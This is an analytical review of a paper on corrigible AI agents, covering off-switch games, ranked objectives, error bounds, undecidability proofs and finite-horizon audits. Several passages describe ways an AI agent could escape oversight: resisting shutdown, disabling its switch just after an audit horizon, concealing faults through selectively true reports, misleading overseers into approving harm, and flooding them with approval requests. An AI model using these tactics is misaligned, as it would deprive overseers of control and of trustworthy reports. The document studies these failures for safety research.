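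Suppose the action is worth 10 to the overseer with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the overseer knows which case applies, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the overseer switches the agent off in the bad case. An agent with the same objective as the overseer therefore has a reason to keep the switch working.

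This reason disappears if the overseer makes too many mistakes. If they decide correctly with probability q, waiting is worth 6q − 4(1 − q) = 10q − 4, which is more than 2 only if q is above 0.6. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two other ways the incentive can fail. An agent that regards its goal as settled learns nothing from the overseer's decision. An agent that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and decide for itself. *Corrigibility Transformation* adds that the result applies only to an agent that is already trying to maximize a human's utility, and building such an agent is an open problem.

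Garber and colleagues extended the game in 2025 to cases where the agent and the overseer each see only part of the situation. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes their result: private information can lead even an agent that shares its overseer's goals to resist shutdown. Nayebi adapts this version, adds messages from the agent to the overseer, and rewards the agent directly for waiting, so the agent waits whether or not the overseer's judgment is good.

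### Five ranked objectives

The agent receives a score for each of five objectives, listed here from the highest priority to the lowest:

| Objective | Score |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off |
| Switch access | Minus the change, compared with doing nothing, in how likely the agent thinks it is that the switch works |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
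| Low impact | Minus the average change, compared with doing nothing, in a list of measures the designer chooses |
| Task reward | The value of the outcome, between −B and B |

The measures of impact range from 0 to 1. They can include whether the agent's objectives are unchanged and the best chance anyone else would have of shutting the agent down within k steps if the agent did nothing. The second measure is a version of "the system can still be stopped" with a deadline.

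Objectives are ranked lexicographically if, as with letters in a dictionary, a lower one matters only when all the higher ones are tied. Nayebi approximates this ranking by multiplying the scores by weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0 and adding them up. The weights must meet three conditions:

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅ / |c_min|

Here c_min is the mildest nonzero penalty that the low-impact objective can give. If B = 1 and c_min = −0.5, the weights 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 meet the conditions, since 10 > 9.5, 6 > 3.5 and 5 > 4.

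Theorem 1 states that an agent maximizing this sum always waits, sends only true messages and has no measured impact. Among the messages that remain, it chooses the one with the highest expected task reward. The proof compares the lowest score the agent can get by behaving well with the highest it can get by misbehaving:

| The agent's choice | Lowest score for the first option | Highest score for the second | Margin |
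|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, or act without approval | 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2 | −10 + 6 + 1 = −3 | Δ₁ = 1 |
| While waiting, tell the truth or lie | 10 + 6 − 5 − 1 = 10 | 10 − 6 + 1 = 5 | Δ₂ = 5 |
| While waiting and truthful, have no impact or some impact | 10 + 6 − 1 = 15 | 10 + 6 − 2.5 + 1 = 14.5 | Δ₃ = 0.5 |

The weight for switch access, α₂, appears in none of the conditions. In this one-round game, the agent can disable the switch only by acting immediately, which the first comparison already excludes.

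The theorem shows that the agent always leaves the shutdown decision to the overseer. It assumes bounded halting rather than proving it. The rules of the game guarantee that the agent halts when the overseer switches it off, because the overseer's reply takes effect in the same round.

Nayebi also proves that no single reward function can meet all five conditions from 2015 in every environment of a certain kind, and presents the separate objectives as a way around this result. In those environments the agent can, for example, rewire its reward to a constant more than twice as high as any genuine reward. But a weighted sum of objectives is also a single number, so an agent that could rewire the sum in this way would do so. The design avoids this because the game doesn't let the agent rewire the sum, and because the agent can count a change to its objectives as an impact.

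### When the agent learns its objectives imperfectly

A real agent would have to learn these scores from data. Theorem 2 allows for two kinds of error. The model error ε_model is the largest gap, in any situation, between the learned total score and the true one. The control error ε_ctrl is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best possible score. A failure means that the agent acts or switches itself off without asking, lies, or has a measurable impact. Its probability is at most

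C (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model), where C = 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃

In the example, C = 1 + 0.2 + 2 = 3.2. If both errors are 0.01, the failure probability is at most 3.2 × 0.05 = 0.16.

That limit is high for such small errors. The total score can range from −30 to 17, so an error of 0.01 is about 1/4,700 of the range. Multiplying the first four weights by ten would lower the limit to about 0.5% if the errors stayed the same. But the errors could plausibly grow tenfold too, because the weights multiply any mistakes in the learned scores, and the limit would then be 4.7%.

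The paper's abstract refers to objectives learned to a given mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any situation, which is much harder to establish. For example, a learned measure of truthfulness might be accurate in almost every conversation and badly wrong in a few that its training data did not cover.

The first version, from July 2025, called the framework "implementable" and proposed ways to calculate the scores for language models. For example, the deference score could be the probability the model assigns to a stop token. The workshop version omits these proposals and states that the results are not a turnkey solution for current language models.

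Corrigibility does not guarantee a good outcome. Suppose an action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything. The corrigible agent asks to take the action, receives approval, and produces −2, which is worse than shutting down. Nayebi proves that the average outcome is at least zero under Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution, but assumes vigilance instead of requiring the agent to ensure it. An agent that misleads the overseer into approving a harmful action therefore violates this assumption but may still meet every requirement of the design.

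With errors, the overall average reward is at least g minus (B + g) times the limit on the failure probability, where g is the average task reward in cases without a failure. For g = 0.5 and the numbers above, this lower bound is 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.16 = 0.26.

### What changes over many rounds

Theorem 3 extends the game to T rounds and lets the agent create new agents. The new agents inherit the five objectives by definition, so Nayebi doesn't have to prove that a parent would choose obedient successors. Nayebi also adds a "control meter" that runs from 0 (full oversight) to 1 (no oversight). The agent may not make a move that raises the meter's expected value above what it would be if the agent did nothing.

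If the agent makes no errors, it never fails in any of the T rounds. This requires that later rewards never outweigh a violation now. With a discount factor γ, by which the agent multiplies a reward for each round of delay, every margin must exceed

2γ (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) / (1 − γ)

The weights in the example add up to 30 and the smallest margin is 0.5, so γ has to be below 1/121. The agent must value a reward in the next round at less than 1% of the same reward now. No choice of weights satisfies the condition if γ is 1/9 or more, because Δ₃ is always smaller than α₄ and the other three safety weights are all larger than α₄. The proof in the first version puts the limit as high as 1/3, but it does not account for the fact that raising α₄ also forces up the weights above it. For larger γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards.

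For an agent with errors, the failure probability over all rounds is at most

(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model / (1 − γ)) · C_Δ · (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

where C_Δ is calculated like C but with smaller margins, so it is larger than 3.2. If γ is below 1/121, adding a second round multiplies the limit by more than 122. With errors of 0.01, the limit for two rounds is above 19, and a limit above 1 on a probability conveys nothing. Discounting causes this problem. A lie in round ten reduces the agent's total score by only γ⁹ times as much as a lie in the first round, so an agent can be almost optimal and still lie in round ten.

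The theorem's other two guarantees are also weak. If no failure occurs, the probability that the control meter ever exceeds λ is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For λ = 0.9 and ten rounds, this bound allows a 96% chance of losing nearly all control. The guarantee of net benefit requires the expected task reward to be at least B in every round. Since B is the maximum reward, the agent would have to achieve it every time, and the theorem's formula would then allow no error at all.

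### Which objectives are safety properties

Deference corresponds to the requirement that the agent never act without approval, G(*act* ⇒ *approved*). This is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by blocking unapproved actions.

Truthfulness is a safety property too. The first false message violates G(*send* ⇒ *true*), and no later correction can undo the violation. To detect it, the observer needs a log that records the facts as well as the messages. An agent that sends nothing satisfies the requirement vacuously, and an agent that tells only convenient truths also satisfies it.

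Nayebi acknowledges in the proof that a true message can omit crucial information, and the workshop version relies on the low-impact objective to block misleading truths that lead to irreversible outcomes. In the pumping station example, there are three faults, and the overseer stops the station only if the agent reports at least two. If the task reward is mistakenly 1 for pumping and 0 for stopping, a full report earns 0 and a report of one fault earns 1. Both reports are true, and neither changes the switch or the agent's objectives. If impact is measured only by changes to the switch and the objectives, the agent conceals two faults, because under Theorem 1 it chooses the message with the highest expected task reward. The designer could also measure the condition of the pumps, but would have to think of it beforehand.

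Switch access is harder to classify because the score depends on the agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that a power cable is a spare, and the overseer, who doesn't know either, approves its removal. Removing the cable disables the switch, but the agent's estimate of whether the switch works doesn't change, so the agent loses no points. The score also compares this estimate with what the agent would have expected had it done nothing, so it depends on a run that never happened. If a log recorded both estimates at every step, "the two are always equal" would be a safety property of that log, but it wouldn't guarantee that the switch works. To guarantee that, the designer needs a requirement about the switch itself, such as G *switch works*, which is also a safety property. Low impact has the same problem because it also compares the agent's beliefs with a hypothetical case.

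The task reward is not a trace property, and neither is the 2015 condition on maximizing U_N. Net human benefit isn't one either, because it is an average over runs, like a system's mean response time. "The agent fails with probability at most 0.16" is a requirement on the probabilities of runs, although "the agent never fails" can be a safety property of a log that records enough.

### Why no test works for every agent

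The theorems apply only while the agent keeps its five objectives. If an attacker overwrites them, an overseer would like to test whether the modified agent can still violate corrigibility. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can answer this question for every agent and environment. The proof is short:

1. Suppose there were such a test.
2. Take any computer program P. Build an agent that runs P, does nothing else, and commits one forbidden act if P halts.
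3. This agent violates corrigibility exactly if P halts.
4. The test would therefore determine whether any given program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. ∎

"The agent never commits a forbidden act" is a safety property, and an invariant, even though the theorem shows that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program satisfies it. A requirement is a safety property if any violation can be identified from a finite log, whereas the theorem is about predicting which logs a program can produce.

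The only difficulty is confirming that an agent is safe. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) classifies the opposite requirement, "a bad state eventually occurs", as a co-safety property, meaning that a finite prefix can prove it. If an agent can commit a forbidden act, a search through ever longer runs will eventually find it. If the agent is safe, the search may never end, and the verifier cannot tell whether searching further would find a violation.

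An overseer can sometimes enforce a rule that they cannot check in advance. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), show that the policies enforceable by accepting or rejecting a program before it runs are exactly the decidable ones. A monitor that observes the program as it runs can also enforce some undecidable policies, because it only has to predict the next step and intervene if that step would break the rule. It could stop the agent in the proof just before the forbidden act without determining whether P would halt. This works only if the monitor can observe the act and the attacker cannot modify the monitor as well.

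The theorem also does not prevent anyone from verifying a particular agent. The toy agent, for example, has so few states that a verifier can check all its steps. Nayebi accepts that restricting agents to a class for which the question is decidable would avoid the problem, but considers this unlikely in practice.

### Whether a more powerful verifier would help

Nayebi also argues that the problem remains no matter how powerful the verifier becomes. The argument uses the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks questions by the quantifiers that come before a check a computer can finish. "There is a step at which the program halts" is in Σ₁ because it begins with "there is". "At every step, the program is still running" is in Π₁ because it begins with "for every". Each further switch between the two quantifiers raises the level by one, as in "for every input there is a step at which the program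 halts". A question in both Σ₁ and Π₁ is decidable, because the verifier can search for a proof of "yes" and a proof of "no" at the same time, and one of the searches will succeed.

The corollary covers programs with access to an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly answers questions up to level Σₖ. According to the corollary, it is still undecidable whether an agent with this access ever violates corrigibility, and this question lies at level Πₖ₊₁.

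The statement "the agent ever violates corrigibility" begins with "there is a time", so it belongs to Σₖ₊₁, not to Πₖ₊₁ as the corollary states. The published proof places the opposite statement, that the agent never violates corrigibility, at Πₖ₊₁. If the corollary were right, then without an oracle (k = 0) the question would be in both Σ₁ and Π₁ and therefore decidable, which contradicts the theorem just proved.

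The problem is still undecidable after this correction, but Nayebi's conclusion that no oversight method of finite power can certify safety without a time limit is too broad. The corollary gives the agents the same oracle as the verifier. If only the verifier had an oracle for the halting problem, it could determine whether any ordinary agent ever commits a forbidden act. Hamlen and colleagues are more precise, placing the limit where the enforcement mechanism is no more powerful than the programs it checks. This doesn't help overseers in practice, since nobody can build such an oracle, but it shows that the question about ordinary agents stays at the lowest undecidable level of the hierarchy.

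### Checking a fixed number of steps

The question becomes decidable if the verifier asks only whether the agent can violate corrigibility within a finite horizon of H steps. If each step has finitely many possible outcomes, the verifier can simulate every possible run up to step H.

A deadline limits how long an observer must wait for proof that the agent failed to halt, and a horizon limits how far a verifier must search for a violation of any part of the specification. But a deadline makes the requirement stricter, because an agent that halts within five steps also halts eventually, while a horizon makes it weaker, because an agent that satisfies the specification for H steps may violate it at the next.

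Simulating every outcome can take far too long. With two possible outcomes per step, 300 steps allow 2³⁰⁰ different runs. Nayebi therefore proposes a faster test based on random samples. The verifier simulates the agent many times for H steps, adds random noise to each result to protect private data, and accepts the agent if the estimated rate of violations is below 1/4.

Nayebi's definition of safety requires the probability of a violation within H steps to be exactly zero, and this test cannot establish that. An agent that commits a violation in one run out of ten will almost certainly pass if the verifier takes enough samples, because its rate is below 1/4. A stricter threshold would catch this agent but not one that commits violations more rarely. To have a 95% chance of seeing a violation that occurs once in a million runs, the verifier needs about three million runs.

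Better sampling cannot close this gap entirely. Suppose an agent flips 100 coins to assign values to the 100 variables of a logical formula, and misbehaves only if the assignment makes the formula true. The probability of a violation is zero exactly if no assignment makes the formula true. If just one does, the agent misbehaves on average once in 2¹⁰⁰ runs, which is too rare for sampling to find. A fast and exact test for violations would therefore determine, for every formula, whether any assignment makes it true, and no known algorithm does that in polynomial time. Nayebi's claim that finite-horizon safety can be checked quickly is therefore justified only for violations that are reasonably frequent.

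### Beyond the horizon

The simplest way to pass the test is to wait until after the horizon to disable the switch. An agent that counts its steps and disables its switch at step H + 1 has a perfect record up to step H. The agent in the undecidability proof does the same if its program P halts just after the horizon.

In a January 2026 talk, Nayebi recommended repeated audits instead of a single one. If the verifier audits the agent every a steps, and each audit looks H steps ahead, the verifier will find any violation that an audit can detect at least H − a steps in advance. With a horizon of 1,000 steps and an audit every 400, the overseer has at least 600 steps to respond. With an audit every 1,000 steps, the warning could come one step before the violation, which is too late if the system needs six steps to shut down safely.

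Each audit also has to start from the agent's actual state and simulate its surroundings correctly, including the people it deals with. Small undetected risks add up over many audits. A 0.1% risk of a violation in each stretch between audits becomes a risk of about 63% over 1,000 stretches.

Repeating the audit does not reveal every failure. If an agent must eventually report a broken switch but has no deadline, it can postpone the report past the end of every audit without violating the requirement. If the deadline is longer than H, the agent can still postpone the report past the end of a single audit. An agent might also send its overseer so many harmless requests for approval that they stop reading them. Every request is truthful and every action has approval, so no audit finds a violation of either rule, even though the overseer no longer makes the decisions.
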